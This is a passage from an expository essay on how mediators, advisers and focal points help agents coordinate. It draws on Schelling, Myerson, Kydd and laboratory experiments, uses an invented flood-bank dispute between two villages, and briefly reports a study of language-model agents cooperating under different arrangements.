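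Some agents have information to pass on as well as moves to coordinate. Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz (2023), in *The Value of Mediation in Long Cheap Talk*, studied a sender who knows the facts and a receiver who must act on them, like a prosecutor and a judge. Talk is "cheap" if it doesn't bind anyone or directly affect anyone's payoff, and "long" if it can go on for as many rounds as the players like. When the receiver has only two possible actions, a mediator can't improve on long cheap talk for either player, but in some games with three actions, a mediator makes both better off. According to earlier work that Arieli and colleagues review, talk can replace the mediator completely if at least three senders know the facts.

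Even where conversation does as well as a mediator, it may take many more messages. Under the revelation principle, a standard result, a mediator can reproduce whatever a conversation achieves in equilibrium. Each player reports what it knows in a single message, and the mediator sends each player one recommendation.

Agents who can't fully trust an adviser may do better to limit its role than to replace it. *One-Shot Public Mediated Talk* proves that players can reach any correlated equilibrium with rational probabilities in a single round, in which they send private messages to the adviser and it then makes a public announcement.

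Rock, paper, scissors illustrates how this could work in Chicken, though the example is not from the paper. Each agent secretly sends its choice to an umpire, who announces the losing choice, or the shared one if they tie. An agent yields if it hears its own choice and otherwise holds course. If both choose at random, they tie a third of the time and both yield. Otherwise, the loser yields and the winner holds course. An agent that hears its own choice can't tell whether it tied or lost, so the result is exactly Aumann's scheme.

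As long as one agent chooses at random, the other can't improve its odds by favouring a move such as rock. The umpire only has to keep the choices secret and announce the result honestly. It doesn't need to know the payoffs or draw anything at random, so the agents ask much less of it than the villages asked of the engineer.

### Reputation and commitment

In Aumann's scheme, agents follow the advice because of what they expect each other to do, so nobody needs to watch or restrain them. In the mediated Prisoner's Dilemma, they follow it because they have given up the ability to do otherwise. Agents may also follow advice because they will meet again, or because others will hear if they disobey.

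Suppose two agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, and after each round there is a chance δ that they will play another. An adviser tells them to cooperate until one of them disobeys, and then to defect for good. If both always obey, each gets 3 a round, for an expected total of 3 / (1 − δ). An agent that disobeys in the first round gets 5 in that round and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + δ / (1 − δ). Obeying is at least as good if δ is 1/2 or more. Advice to cooperate, which failed in a single game, can therefore work in a repeated one, as in Myerson's example of a friendly equilibrium that rewards earlier cooperation.

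Reputation is a weaker reason to follow advice when the advice is private, because others often can't tell who obeyed. If an agent holds course in Chicken, an onlooker can't tell whether the adviser told it to or it ignored an instruction to yield. A collision shows that somebody disobeyed, since the adviser never tells both to hold course, but it doesn't show who. The adviser could publish its recommendations afterwards so that later partners could check. Publishing wouldn't help with agents who meet only once and without witnesses, because they have no reputation to protect.

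*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these arrangements and proves that delegation, repetition, a sufficiently detailed record of past conduct, and contracts with side payments can each sustain any outcome that all players prefer to some Nash equilibrium. Repetition and records of past conduct do so only if the chance of further rounds is high enough. Under all four arrangements, mutual defection remains an equilibrium in the paper's dilemmas, so cooperation is possible but not guaranteed.

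They then had six language-model agents, built on models from 2024 and 2025, play the Prisoner's Dilemma and three similar games, with each agent told to maximise its own points. On a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 the payoff when everyone cooperates, the agents averaged 0.07 with no arrangement. Reputation raised the average to between 0.23 and 0.32, depending on how much history the agents saw. Repetition raised it to 0.59, a mediator to 0.70 and contracts to 0.80. Each pairing ran only three times, and the gap between repetition and a mediator is smaller than the stated margins of error, but the agents did better under every arrangement than with none.

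The agents had to design the mediators themselves and vote on which one to use. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and a game about trust, mutual delegation was an equilibrium under 80 to 89 per cent of their proposals. But two of the weaker models, GPT-4o and a Qwen model, often failed to delegate to the winning mediator, which suggests that an arrangement can fail when agents have good reason to use it but don't see that reason.

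Agents can also bind themselves without a mediator. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* discusses contracts in which each side's promise takes effect only if the other side makes one too. In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), each agent submits a program that can read the other's before choosing a move. One program cooperates if the two programs are identical and defects otherwise. If both agents submit it, both cooperate and get 3. If only one does, the other agent faces defection and gets at most 1.

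The agents still need a lot in common. Their programs have to match character for character, so two agents who had the same idea but wrote it differently would both defect. Each program must also be able to read the other, unless each agent can work out for itself what the other will do.

The agents could also bind themselves to results other than mutual cooperation. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any combination of strategies that gives each player at least as much as it could secure if the others did their worst. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that minimum is 1, so one pair of programs could have the first agent always cooperate and the second cooperate half the time, for average payoffs of 1.5 and 4. Commitment removes the temptation to defect, but it leaves the agents with many possible agreements, each of which needs its own program. If they can't discuss which one to use, they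 again have to look for one that stands out to both.

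## How one adviser becomes the obvious choice

In one of the puzzles Schelling gave his informal sample, one person has lost $16 and another has found it. Under the house rules, neither can keep any money until they agree on a reward. The owner offers $2 and the finder demands half. The house then makes each write down a claim without further discussion, and it will take the money if the claims total more than $16. While they are thinking, a well-known and respected mediator walks in. He can't join in the bargaining, but he suggests to each that the owner take $11 and the finder $5, and tells each that the other is hearing the same suggestion. All eight people who played the owner and all seven who played the finder followed his suggestion.

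Fifteen people is a tiny sample, but by comparison, only 58 per cent of pairs would have matched in Schelling's version of heads or tails, where the players' interests also conflicted. The mediator had no power over either player. An owner and a finder don't have equal claims, so an even split wasn't the obvious answer, and the mediator's suggestion was the only one both players could see. They even accepted his rounding, although an exact two-to-one split would have given the finder $5.33.

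Schelling argued that a mediator can create a focal point where none exists, through "his power to make a dramatic suggestion". He thought negotiators often accept a mediator's proposal more out of resignation than because it is fair. Fact-finding reports seemed to him to work the same way, in that the specific figure they suggest matters more than the facts.

The bystander who directs traffic in Schelling's other example has less standing than the mediator, since the drivers may never have seen him before. But he is in the middle of the intersection, where every driver can see him and can tell that the others see him too, and nobody else is giving directions. If a second bystander stepped out and pointed the other way, the first would lose most of his influence, even if he directed traffic just as well as before.

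### Myerson's focal arbitrator

Myerson, in *Justice, Institutions, and Multiple Equilibria*, uses this idea to explain authority. He imagines strangers sitting in a circle, all wearing name tags, who must each write down one player's name. If they all write the same name, that player gets $200 and everyone else gets $100. Otherwise they get nothing. Just before they write, somebody walks in, puts a big shiny crown on one player's head and leaves. Now each player can expect the others to name the one with the crown.

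The crown works because of custom. In a society that marked its leaders with a special staff, the players might ignore the crown and name whoever held the staff. The crown also works only because the players need to name the same person. If each player instead got $100 every time anybody wrote that player's name, each would write their own name, regardless of who wore the crown.

Myerson's main example is the game of rival claimants, which appeared earlier with an asset worth 9. In his version, $20 is lying on the ground between two people. Each can claim it or leave, and if both claim it, they fight and each loses, say, $1.

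| Rival claimants | Second player claims | Second player leaves |
|---|---|---|
| **First player claims** | −1, −1 | 20, 0 |
| **First player leaves** | 0, 20 | 0, 0 |

As before, in two of the equilibria one player claims and the other leaves, and in the third both choose at random and expect to gain nothing. If the players can keep fighting, at a cost of $1 each per minute, the third equilibrium becomes a war of attrition that lasts 9.8 minutes on average.

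On Myerson's imaginary island, pairs of people play this game every day. A pair could ask a third islander to arbitrate. This focal arbitrator can't force anyone to do anything. But if he recommends that the first player claim the money, and the second player expects the first to follow that advice, she does better to leave with nothing than to lose money in a fight. A fair arbitrator could toss a coin, which gives each player an expected $10. But the loser will want another toss, and if he can get one from a second arbitrator, the first toss settles nothing. Myerson suggests that oracles could solve this problem, because nobody can appeal if everybody believes that a spirit won't answer the same question twice.

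The islanders could also appoint a leader to settle every dispute. They could choose the eldest, the tallest, the one with the loudest voice or the winner of a chess tournament. Any of these would do, as long as everyone expected everyone else to obey the same person. An office gives its holder authority by creating this expectation, so once a leader loses an election, the islanders ignore instructions they would have followed the day before.

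A shared idea of justice can make an arbitrator unnecessary. Myerson borrows a puzzle from the economist Kaushik Basu, who asked why a visitor to a city pays her taxi driver after getting out of the car. The driver might fight her for the fare, but he could threaten a woman walking past in the same way. If either woman dropped $20 in front of him, the choices and payoffs would be identical. The outcomes differ because the driver and the passenger both understand that her $20 is now his, while he and the pedestrian both understand that the pedestrian's $20 is still hers. This works even if none of them cares about justice, as long as they expect each other to act on it.

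The islanders may also come to expect something unjust. If they expect a bully to claim everything, each of them does best to give way to him.

### What makes an adviser stand out

Schelling's and Myerson's examples suggest that an adviser is more likely to stand out if they are the only one of their kind, have been chosen before, hold an office or are equally distant from both sides, though neither writer lists such qualities.

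Being the only one of a kind can matter more than being prominent. When Schelling's maps showed many houses and a single crossroads, people chose the crossroads. If the two villages with the damaged flood bank know three equally respected engineers and one surveyor, they may do better to pick the surveyor.

A small precedent can make one option the obvious choice. In another of Schelling's puzzles, two players had to choose the same letter out of five, and each knew only their own prize for each letter. One player proposed R, which suited him best, and the umpire then banned further communication. Five of the eight people in the proposer's role wrote R, as did eight of the nine in the other role. Schelling argued that they would still choose R if the umpire then swapped their prizes, since they had no other letter to agree on. In a mock election, he promised people a reward for voting with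 the majority on the second ballot. One candidate had led the first ballot by 29 votes to 28, and 20 of the 22 people voted for him on the second. An adviser whom the villages consulted once, years ago, may have a similar advantage over one they have never used.

If an adviser holds an office, such as district drainage officer, both villages can name the office without knowing who holds it. Schelling used daylight saving time as an example of what an official can do. A majority who want to do everything an hour earlier can't organise it among themselves, but if they get the legislature to change the clocks, everybody changes their schedule together. The minority who opposed the change then find it just as hard to organise a return to the old hours.

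An adviser's distance from both villages matters because each village is looking for someone the other would also choose. The upstream village has little reason to expect its neighbour to pick the upstream headman's cousin. An outsider avoids this problem, as long as both villages know of her. Schelling had heard that in countries without a strong tradition of honest business, some firms deliberately chose a few directors from a culture with a better reputation for honesty.

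All these cues depend on what the two sides already know about each other's world, so agents without a shared culture would have to find an adviser some other way.

The best adviser won't be the obvious choice unless each side expects the other to choose that adviser too. Suppose the upstream village has heard of a hydrologist whose plan would be worth 12 to each village, while the engineer's would be worth 10, and that villages which follow different advisers get nothing. The upstream village should choose the hydrologist only if it thinks there is more than a 10/22 chance, or about 45 per cent, that the downstream village will too. If the downstream village has never heard of her, it can't choose her. If it has heard of her but doesn't know that the upstream village has, it faces the same calculation and may settle for the engineer. Both villages could know that the hydrologist is better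 and still choose the engineer, because neither knows that the other has heard of the hydrologist.

### When each side has its own candidate

The villages may end up bargaining over which adviser to follow instead of which plan to adopt. Suppose adviser A would recommend a plan worth 7 to the upstream village and 3 to the downstream village, while adviser B would recommend the reverse. The upstream village would then prefer A, and the downstream village would prefer B.

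| Choice of adviser | Downstream village follows A | Downstream village follows B |
|---|---|---|
| **Upstream village follows A** | 7, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Upstream village follows B** | 0, 0 | 3, 7 |

Both villages following A is an equilibrium, and so is both following B. If neither adviser stands out, there is also an equilibrium in which each village picks its own favourite with probability 0.7. The upstream village then gets 7 × 0.3 = 2.1 on average by following A and 3 × 0.7 = 2.1 by following B, so it can't do better by changing its odds, and the same holds for the downstream village. They match only when exactly one of them picks the adviser it likes less, which happens with probability 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. Each village averages 2.1, less than the 3 it would get if both followed the adviser it likes less.

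A neutral adviser whose plan is worth 5 to each village would help both, and neither has to be confident that the other will choose that adviser. Suppose the downstream village will either choose the neutral adviser or divide its choices between A and B as before. The upstream village does better to choose the neutral adviser if it thinks the downstream village is more than about 30 per cent likely to do the same.

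Experiments suggest that people will settle on a compromise if it treats both sides equally. *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2019) describes two games from earlier work by Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden. In one, players who made the same choice could get 10 and 9, 9 and 10, or 9 and 9, and 69 per cent chose the equal option. In the other, the third option paid 9 and 8, and only 5.6 per cent chose it, although it was still the odd one out. An adviser who differs from the two partisans but is slightly worse for one side than either of them may therefore attract hardly anyone. Even when 69 per cent of players choose the compromise, both players would choose it in only a little under half of all pairs.

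If the villages have no neutral candidate, they could toss a coin to choose between A and B. Before the toss, each village's expected payoff is 5, the same as with the neutral adviser. They can generate a shared coin toss by each sending the other one bit, but the loser must not be able to demand another toss. Villages that expect many floods could instead alternate between A and B, or keep one adviser for every flood if they can't predict which village she will favour each time.

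Even if the villages can't communicate, one adviser may be more prominent than the other. The village she disfavours should accept her if it expects the other village to choose her, because 3 is better than nothing. Schelling found people willing to accept this sort of disadvantage. In one version of his parachute problem, A knew where B had landed but B didn't know where A was, and each knew what the other knew. Most people in B's position stayed where they were, and nearly all in A's position walked the whole way.

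The villages might also disagree about how to choose the adviser, then about how to settle that disagreement, and in principle this could go on forever. Myerson's account suggests that it stops once they reach a method whose result they already expect each other to respect. The islanders can choose a leader by chess tournament because they share that expectation without having negotiated it. Two villages that both regard a coin toss as final can likewise settle the matter with one. If they share no such expectation, asking a third party won't help them, and they may end up in a war of attrition over whom to ask.

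So the objection is right that an adviser can't create agreement between agents who start with nothing in common. But choosing an adviser may still be easier than choosing a plan, because the agents can use the same adviser for many disputes, and the adviser's leanings may partly even out across them.

### How well people coordinate when their interests conflict

In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) tested whether people still follow an obvious cue when it favours one of them. People chose between the Sears Tower and a lesser-known Chicago skyscraper, and only had to imagine that they were playing with a University of Chicago student (*Web Appendix to "The Power of Focal Points is Limited"*). When both buildings paid both players the same, 90 per cent of 60 people chose the Sears Tower, so two people picked at random would have met 82 per cent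 of the time. In another version, meeting at one building would give one player $101 and the other $100, and meeting at the other building would reverse the amounts. Only 60 per cent of 99 people then chose the Sears Tower. If people in the two roles behaved alike, a pair would have met 52 per cent of the time, hardly more often than by tossing coins.

They also ran a game in which the two options had the labels X and Y. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020), in *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*, give the results:

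| Prizes for the two players if they match | Share choosing X | Chance that a pair matches |
|---|---|---|
| $5 each | 76% | 64% |
| $5 and $5.10 | 52% | 38% |
| $5 and $6 | 48% | 46% |
| $5 and $10 | 48% | 47% |

When the prizes differed by only ten cents, players made the same choice less often than they would have by tossing coins. Those whom X favoured were less likely to choose it than those it disadvantaged. Crawford and colleagues explain this by level-k thinking, in which each player assumes that the other reasons one step less. A player who expects the other to go for the larger prize gives way, and if both do this, their choices don't match. A player who reasons one step further expects the other to give way, and so insists. If each village expected the other to insist on its own favourite adviser, each might choose the other's favourite.

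The cue may work better when the game looks more like a real negotiation. Isoni, Poulsen and others tested this in 2013 using a board with a base for each of two players. Two discs with cash values lay between the bases, and each player separately decided which to claim. Players kept what they claimed unless both claimed the same disc, in which case neither got anything. The obvious solution was for each to take the nearer disc. When the discs were worth 6 and 5, about three-quarters of the players did so. Players earned an average of 65 per cent of the available money, compared with 49 per cent when both discs were the same distance from both bases. When the discs were worth 10 and 1, the cue raised earnings only from 35 to 37 per cent, which wasn't a significant improvement.

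In real life, people often don't know exactly what an outcome is worth to the other side. Isoni and colleagues thought this might make it easier to follow a cue, because the players couldn't be sure they disagreed. In their 2019 experiment, 118 students each played 30 versions of the board game, with no feedback until the end. In most versions, each player valued one disc slightly or much more than the other, and the two players might or might not prefer the same disc. Players knew both players' values, only their own, or neither's. The table gives the chance that a random pair would have coordinated when one disc was nearer to each base. The larger pair of values is £5 and £16 in the paper's results, but £6 and £15 in its description of the design.

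| What the players knew | Discs worth £10 and £11 | Discs worth £5 and £16 |
|---|---|---|
| Both players' values, which put them in conflict | 58% | 52% |
| Only their own values | 52% | 51% |
| Neither player's values | 64% | 62% |

With the cue, the figure was 80 per cent when both discs were worth £10 to both players. Without it, the figure was between 46 and 50 per cent in all these cases. Players who knew only their own values did no better than those who knew they were in conflict, so uncertainty helped less than the researchers had expected. Players found it hard to ignore their own values. With values of £5 and £16, 82 per cent of those who claimed a single disc took the one worth more to them, although the other player couldn't tell which one that was. A village that knows only which adviser suits it best may make the same mistake by choosing that adviser.

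In other games in the experiment, both players knew they would be better off if they both took the farther disc. With discs worth £10 and £11, pairs coordinated 56 per cent of the time, down from 66 per cent when neither disc was nearer. With discs worth £5 and £16, coordination fell from 77 to 73 per cent, which could have been due to chance. So when both sides know which option is better, a large advantage can outweigh an obvious cue, but a small one may just make them less sure which option to choose.

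Cues that single out a player seem to work better than cues that single out an option. Isoni and colleagues review an experiment by Cooper and colleagues in which coordinating gave one player 600 points and the other 200. Pairs reached the first player's preferred outcome 19 per cent of the time. That rose to 62 per cent when the first player chose first, even though the second couldn't see the choice, and to 96 per cent when the first player could send a non-binding message. This evidence suggests that the villages would do well to let the one that flooded first choose the adviser, if both knew which it was.

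The review also describes a game in which the players agree on which outcomes are better but one always gets more than the other. People coordinated better in this game than when their preferences conflicted, so conflict seems to be the main obstacle, although inequality matters too. Groups of two followed the cue more often than individuals, which is encouraging if the agents are villages or companies. Culture also made a difference, since Indian participants were more likely than Americans to choose an outcome that favoured one side when Jackson and Xing highlighted it.

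These experiments all had people choose buildings, letters or discs, so applying them to the choice of an adviser is an inference. They do suggest that Schelling's fifteen people, who were unanimous, faced a favourable case, because a respected person had spoken to both players and no rival mediator had offered either of them a better deal. If two agents must each think of an adviser, and each can think of one they would prefer, their situation is closer to that of the players choosing between X and Y.

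### Choosing with a few messages

Agents that can communicate a little can choose an adviser by a procedure instead of relying on a cue. Arbitration organisations often give two parties a list of arbitrators and let each strike out some names and rank the rest. *On the Selection of Arbitrators* (de Clippel, Eliaz and Knight, 2014) calls the simultaneous version of this veto-rank and identifies problems with it in theory and in experiments. It proposes an alternative called shortlisting, in which one party shortens the list and the other picks from what is left.

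An invented example shows what can go wrong. The villages have a list of five candidates. A, B and the neutral adviser have the values given above, and the other two are incompetents whose plans would be worth only 1 to each village. Each village strikes out two names and ranks the other three. The candidate with the best combined rank among those neither village struck out wins, and the villages settle ties by lot.

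The procedure turns the choice of adviser into a game of Chicken, in which a village yields by using its vetoes on the incompetents. If both villages yield, the other three candidates tie and each village expects 5. But if the upstream village is sure that its neighbour will yield, it can strike out B and the neutral adviser instead, which leaves only A and gives the upstream village 7. If the downstream village also refuses to yield and strikes out A and the neutral adviser, only the incompetents remain and each village gets 1.

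The villages can avoid that result by shortlisting. Suppose the upstream village cuts the list to three names and the downstream village chooses one of them. Neither has to end up with anyone worse than its third choice, because the upstream village can shortlist its three favourites and the downstream village loses only two names. Going first is an advantage in this example, because the upstream village can shortlist A and the two incompetents, and its neighbour will then choose A. Tossing a coin for who goes first would again be worth 5 to each village.

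Shortlisting also takes less communication than veto-rank. Under veto-rank, there are 60 ways to strike out two of five names and rank the rest, so each village needs 6 bits to report its choice, for a total of 12. Under shortlisting, naming three candidates takes 4 bits, choosing one of them takes 2, and the coin toss takes one bit from each village, for a total of 8. A simple vote, like the one language-model agents held on mediators in the experiment by Tewolde and colleagues, would take even fewer bits, but two voters who disagree can easily tie.

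Both procedures need a list that both sides accept. Arbitration organisations keep their own rosters, and some appoint an arbitrator without giving the parties a say. In that case, the organisation is the adviser the parties have to agree on. Villages with no such organisation would have to draw up the list themselves. That should cause less trouble than choosing an adviser, since a list can include both sides' candidates.

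## What models and experiments show about trusting an adviser

Once the two villages have an adviser, each still has to decide whether to follow her advice. That probably depends on whether it trusts her, which involves several separate beliefs. A village may believe that the engineer knows enough about flood banks, and about this flood, to give good advice. It may believe that she doesn't favour its neighbour, and that she says what she thinks. It may also believe that its neighbour trusts her.

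A village can hold some of these beliefs without the others. The upstream headman's cousin may know the bank better than anyone and describe it truthfully, yet recommend whichever plan suits his own village. An official may be impartial, but want the dispute to end so badly that he tells each village the other has already started work when it hasn't. Even if the upstream village is certain that the engineer is able, fair and honest, it may do better to ignore her if its neighbour has heard a false rumour that she takes bribes.

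Sometimes agents need only believe that the others will follow the adviser. In Schelling's traffic jam, the drivers can see the intersection for themselves and need the bystander only to choose who goes first. An adviser's honesty matters much more when she tells one side something it can't check about the other.

### When a mediator can vouch for both sides

The political scientist Andrew Kydd (2005), in *The Honest Broker*, modelled a mediator who tells each of two players whether the other is trustworthy. Each player can cooperate or defect. Both get 1 if they both cooperate and 0 if they both defect. If only one cooperates, that player loses *a* and the other gets *b*. Kydd calls a player trustworthy if its *b* is at most 1, because it has no reason to exploit a partner who cooperates. A player whose *b* is above 1 has the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma and always defects. Each player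 knows its own *b* but not the other's.

Even a trustworthy player may defect out of fear that the other will defect. If it thinks the other will cooperate with probability *p*, it gets *p* − *a*(1 − *p*) on average by cooperating and *pb* by defecting. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, it should cooperate only if *p* is at least 2/3. A mediator who knows how the other player behaved in an earlier dispute could raise *p* by vouching for that player. But lying doesn't directly reduce the mediator's payoff, so the players have to consider what the mediator wants.

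Suppose the downstream village will do its share of the work if the engineer vouches for the upstream village, and neither village will work if she doesn't. The engineer values a finished bank at 4 and loses 6 if the downstream village works but the upstream village doesn't. She thinks the upstream village has a 0.8 chance of doing its share if its record is good and a 0.4 chance if its record is bad. Vouching is therefore worth 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 6 = 2 to her if the record is good, and 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 6 = −2 if it is bad. Refusing to vouch is worth 0, so she vouches only if the record is good, and the downstream village can believe her.

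Now suppose she doesn't mind if one village exploits the other. Vouching is then worth 3.2 if the record is good and 1.6 if it is bad, so she vouches either way and the downstream village learns nothing from her word. The same happens if she is biased and enjoys seeing the upstream village exploit the downstream one. It also happens if she dislikes exploitation as much as before but values the bank as highly as 20, because vouching for a village with a bad record is then worth 4.4.

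Kydd proves that in a single encounter, a mediator can be honest with both players only if it would rather see both defect than see either exploit the other. He calls such a mediator exploitation-averse. A mediator that wants only to bring about cooperation therefore can't do so by building trust. A biased mediator can still help one side. If the engineer favours the upstream village, she doesn't want it to be exploited, so it can believe what she says about the downstream village. But the downstream village can't believe what she says about the upstream one.

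All this assumes that mediators have no objection to lying as such. If both villages know that the engineer never lies, they don't need to ask what she wants. Kydd (2006) argues that in peace talks, a mediator without that reputation must care about the issue, prefer a moderate settlement and not find conflict too costly in order to be believed. A mediator who prefers a moderate settlement has reason to be honest because a side that breaks a peace deal is more likely to win outright. George Mitchell told the parties in Northern Ireland that his only interest was to help them and the people there. If they had taken this to mean that he didn't mind what they agreed, they should have ignored his assurances about each other, according to Kydd's model.

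A mediator who hopes to be hired again has another reason to be honest. In the repeated version of Kydd's model, the players dismiss a mediator who vouches for someone who then defects. This can keep even a biased mediator honest if the bias isn't too strong. The mediator also has to gain enough from successful cooperation, because the safest way to keep the job is never to vouch for anybody. Kydd thought that the judges at medieval trade fairs, who told merchants whether a prospective partner had kept past contracts, had good reason to protect their reputations. President Clinton had much less reason to do so when he mediated between Israeli and Palestinian leaders in 2000, since he stood to gain a great deal from success and might never have had another such chance.

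Records of real mediation fit this account but are weak evidence for it. Bercovitch and Houston studied 364 mediation efforts since 1945 and found that mediators from the same bloc as the parties tended to be more successful. Kydd takes this as evidence that a continuing relationship is valuable, but disputes within a bloc may also be easier to settle.

In some negotiations, a biased mediator is more believable than a neutral one. Kydd (2002), in *Which Side Are You On*, considered a mediator who knows whether your opponent would fight if you demanded too much. A mediator who only wants peace will urge you to moderate your demands whether or not your opponent would fight. A mediator who shares your aims would give that advice only if it were necessary, so you can believe it. Rauchhaus later found that neutral mediators could also be credible about an opponent's resolve, but he counted mediators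 as neutral if they preferred an outcome between the two proposals, whereas Kydd's neutral mediator had no preference among peaceful outcomes.

The villages should therefore choose an adviser according to what they need to learn. To learn whether its neighbour will do its share, each village needs an adviser who would hate to see that village cheated. To learn whether its neighbour would walk away from a deal, it may do better to ask a friend. If the villages need only a plan that both will follow, neither model applies directly, because the adviser has nothing to reveal about either village.

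### Following a public recommendation

Most laboratory experiments on advice test this simpler case, in which the players know all the payoffs and the adviser only recommends a choice. In *Credible assignments in coordination games* (Van Huyck, Gillette and Battalio, 1992), the experimenter recommended an equilibrium that was worse for both players than another available one, and 48 per cent followed the recommendation. Brandts and MacLeod (1995) found that 31 per cent did so in a different game.

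Kuang, Weber and Dana (2007) report both figures in *How effective is advice from interested parties*. They then ran a similar experiment with students in Pittsburgh. Two players each chose *a*, *b* or *c*. Each player got 6 points if both chose *a*, 5 if both chose *b*, 4 if both chose *c*, and nothing if their choices differed. Without advice, all 20 players chose *a*. When the experimenter recommended *b*, 9 of 18 players chose it.

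The advice made the players worse off, since everyone would have earned 6 points without it. With half the players choosing *a* and half choosing *b*, two players picked at random match only half the time and average 2.75 points each. A player does better by following the advice only if the other player has more than a 6/11 chance (about 55 per cent) of following it. Only half did, so those who followed it earned slightly less on average than those who didn't. If two agents already have an obvious, good choice, an adviser who recommends something else may confuse them.

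Advice can help a lot when the best choice is risky. *Common and almost common knowledge of credible assignments in a coordination game* describes a stag hunt experiment in which most players failed to coordinate on the better equilibrium without a recommendation, but most always did with one. The recommendation worked whether it was common knowledge or only "almost common knowledge". This suggests that agents with little bandwidth may not need every level of knowing what the other knows.

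Advice worked less well in other experiments with risky choices. Kuang and colleagues cite two in which earlier players or a similar source advised people to take a cooperative but risky option, and only 30 to 46 per cent did so.

People also follow recommendations that favour one player over the other. McAdams and Nadler (2005), in *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*, had participants play Hawk-Dove, also called Chicken. Messages that pointed to one equilibrium made that outcome more likely, even when a visibly random device had selected the message. A message from another participant had a significantly stronger effect than the random device only if the researchers had chosen that participant on merit. A random device has no knowledge or character to trust, so players who follow it can only be relying on each other to do the same. The stronger effect of the speaker chosen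 on merit suggests that an adviser's standing can matter too.

### Advisers with something to gain

Kuang and colleagues then added a third player, who made no choice but received 5 points if the other two both chose *b* and nothing otherwise. In some sessions this third player gave the advice, which was always to choose *b*. In others, a student with no stake in the game gave the same advice. The table shows what players chose in the first round.

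| Adviser | Did a third player gain from *b*? | Players | Share choosing *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 20 | 0% |
| The experimenter | No | 18 | 50% |
| None | Yes | 18 | 61% |
| The third player | Yes | 32 | 63% |
| A student with no stake | Yes | 32 | 81% |

Even without advice, most players chose *b* when it benefited somebody else, presumably because it seemed fair to give up one point each so that a third person could get 5. Advice from the neutral student made this choice more common, while advice from the third player had almost no effect. Both players chose *b* in 75 per cent of groups with the neutral adviser, compared with 31 per cent of groups where the adviser had a stake.

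Evdokimov and Garfagnini (2017), in *Third-party manipulation of conflict*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. In their game, two players each chose a hawkish or a dovish action. Two doves got 95 points each, and a dove who met a hawk got 10. A hawk got 95 against another hawk and 105 against a dove, in either case minus a private cost drawn at random between 0 and 95. In the equilibrium without a third party, players choose the hawkish action if their cost is 47.5 or less.

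A third player then learned the first player's cost and publicly announced one of the two actions. In one treatment the third player was a peacemaker, who gained if both players were dovish. In the other, the third player was a provocateur, who wanted the first player to be hawkish and the second dovish. Everyone knew which type they faced. In theory, players should ignore a peacemaker, who would recommend peace whatever the first player's cost was, while a provocateur's announcements could reveal something about that cost.

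In practice, neither kind of third player used the announcements to convey information about the cost. But hawkish messages still made players more hawkish, and dovish messages made them more dovish. Players responded in much the same way to a peacemaker as to a provocateur, and calls for peace worked no better when the peacemaker sent them. Evdokimov and Garfagnini concluded that the messages acted as focal points, as Schelling had suggested.

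The two experiments differ in ways that could explain why their results disagree. The most important difference is that both advisers in Evdokimov and Garfagnini's experiment had a stake in the outcome, while Kuang and colleagues compared an adviser who had a stake with one who didn't. People might respond equally to a peacemaker and a provocateur who both have a stake, but more to an adviser with nothing to gain.

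The players in the two games also had different alternatives to following the advice. In the Pittsburgh game, anyone who suspected the adviser could choose *a*, which was better for both players and easy to identify. In the conflict game, a player with a middling cost wanted to match the other player's choice of hawk or dove but had no good way to predict it, so even a provocateur's message gave them some basis for choosing. Experience may have mattered too. Players in the conflict game played 12 paid rounds and saw the results after each, so they could learn that others responded to the messages, while the Pittsburgh players in the table were making their first choice.

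The evidence that a stake makes advice less effective is also fairly weak. The difference between 63 and 81 per cent amounts to six players out of 32, and it was only just significant on a one-tailed test. When players received the third player's advice in the second round, after a first round with no advice, 15 of 18 (83 per cent) followed it, a slightly higher share than followed the neutral student. Kuang and colleagues left the second round out of their main analysis because the order of play had affected the results.

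A cautious reading of both experiments is that an adviser's interests matter most when both agents would have to give something up for the adviser's benefit and they have another obvious option. Suppose the headman's cousin tells both villages to buy stone from his own quarry. They may well ignore him if they already have a cheaper plan in mind, but they may do as he says if they have no plan and a second flood is coming.

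### Following private recommendations

Private recommendations, like those in Aumann's scheme for Chicken, work only if each agent expects the other to obey. Cason and Sharma (2007), in *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria*, tested such a scheme in a Hawk-Dove game and found people reluctant to follow certain recommendations. People did follow the recommendations when they played against robots that always obeyed.

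To check whether players had acted differently with human opponents out of kindness or resentment, Cason and Sharma ran a version in which a real person received each robot's earnings. Players still followed the recommendations. Although the players understood the game and had no reason to suspect the adviser, the recommendations had evidently failed between humans because each player doubted that the other would comply.

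In *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, Duffy and Feltovich (2010) varied the quality of the advice given to players in a game of Chicken. Players received private recommendations and knew how often the adviser would draw each combination. They followed the recommendations only if these formed a correlated equilibrium that was better for them than the available Nash equilibria. They didn't follow a scheme that promised even higher payoffs but gave players a reason to disobey, or a correlated equilibrium that left both players worse off than any Nash equilibrium. The players seem to have judged the adviser's method for themselves rather than obeying automatically.

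An adviser who knows more than the agents can either tell them what to do or tell them the facts. Dasgupta, Fiala and Mol (2024) designed recommendations that revealed only part of the relevant information and in theory should have produced the best result for the group. In an online experiment with 2,600 people, these did no better than revealing everything, because people didn't follow the recommendations often enough, even when individual and group interests coincided. They followed them even less often when those interests clashed. Explaining the facts may therefore be the better policy when the adviser can send that much information, though an adviser who can send only a bit or two has to rely on the agents doing as they are told.

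### Telling a mediator the truth

*Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020) tested whether a mediator can get honest reports from two sides that have reason to lie. The experiment used the model by Horner and colleagues, with a computer as the mediator. The computer kept each side's report secret and followed the rules that should in theory produce the most peace, and the participants knew those rules.

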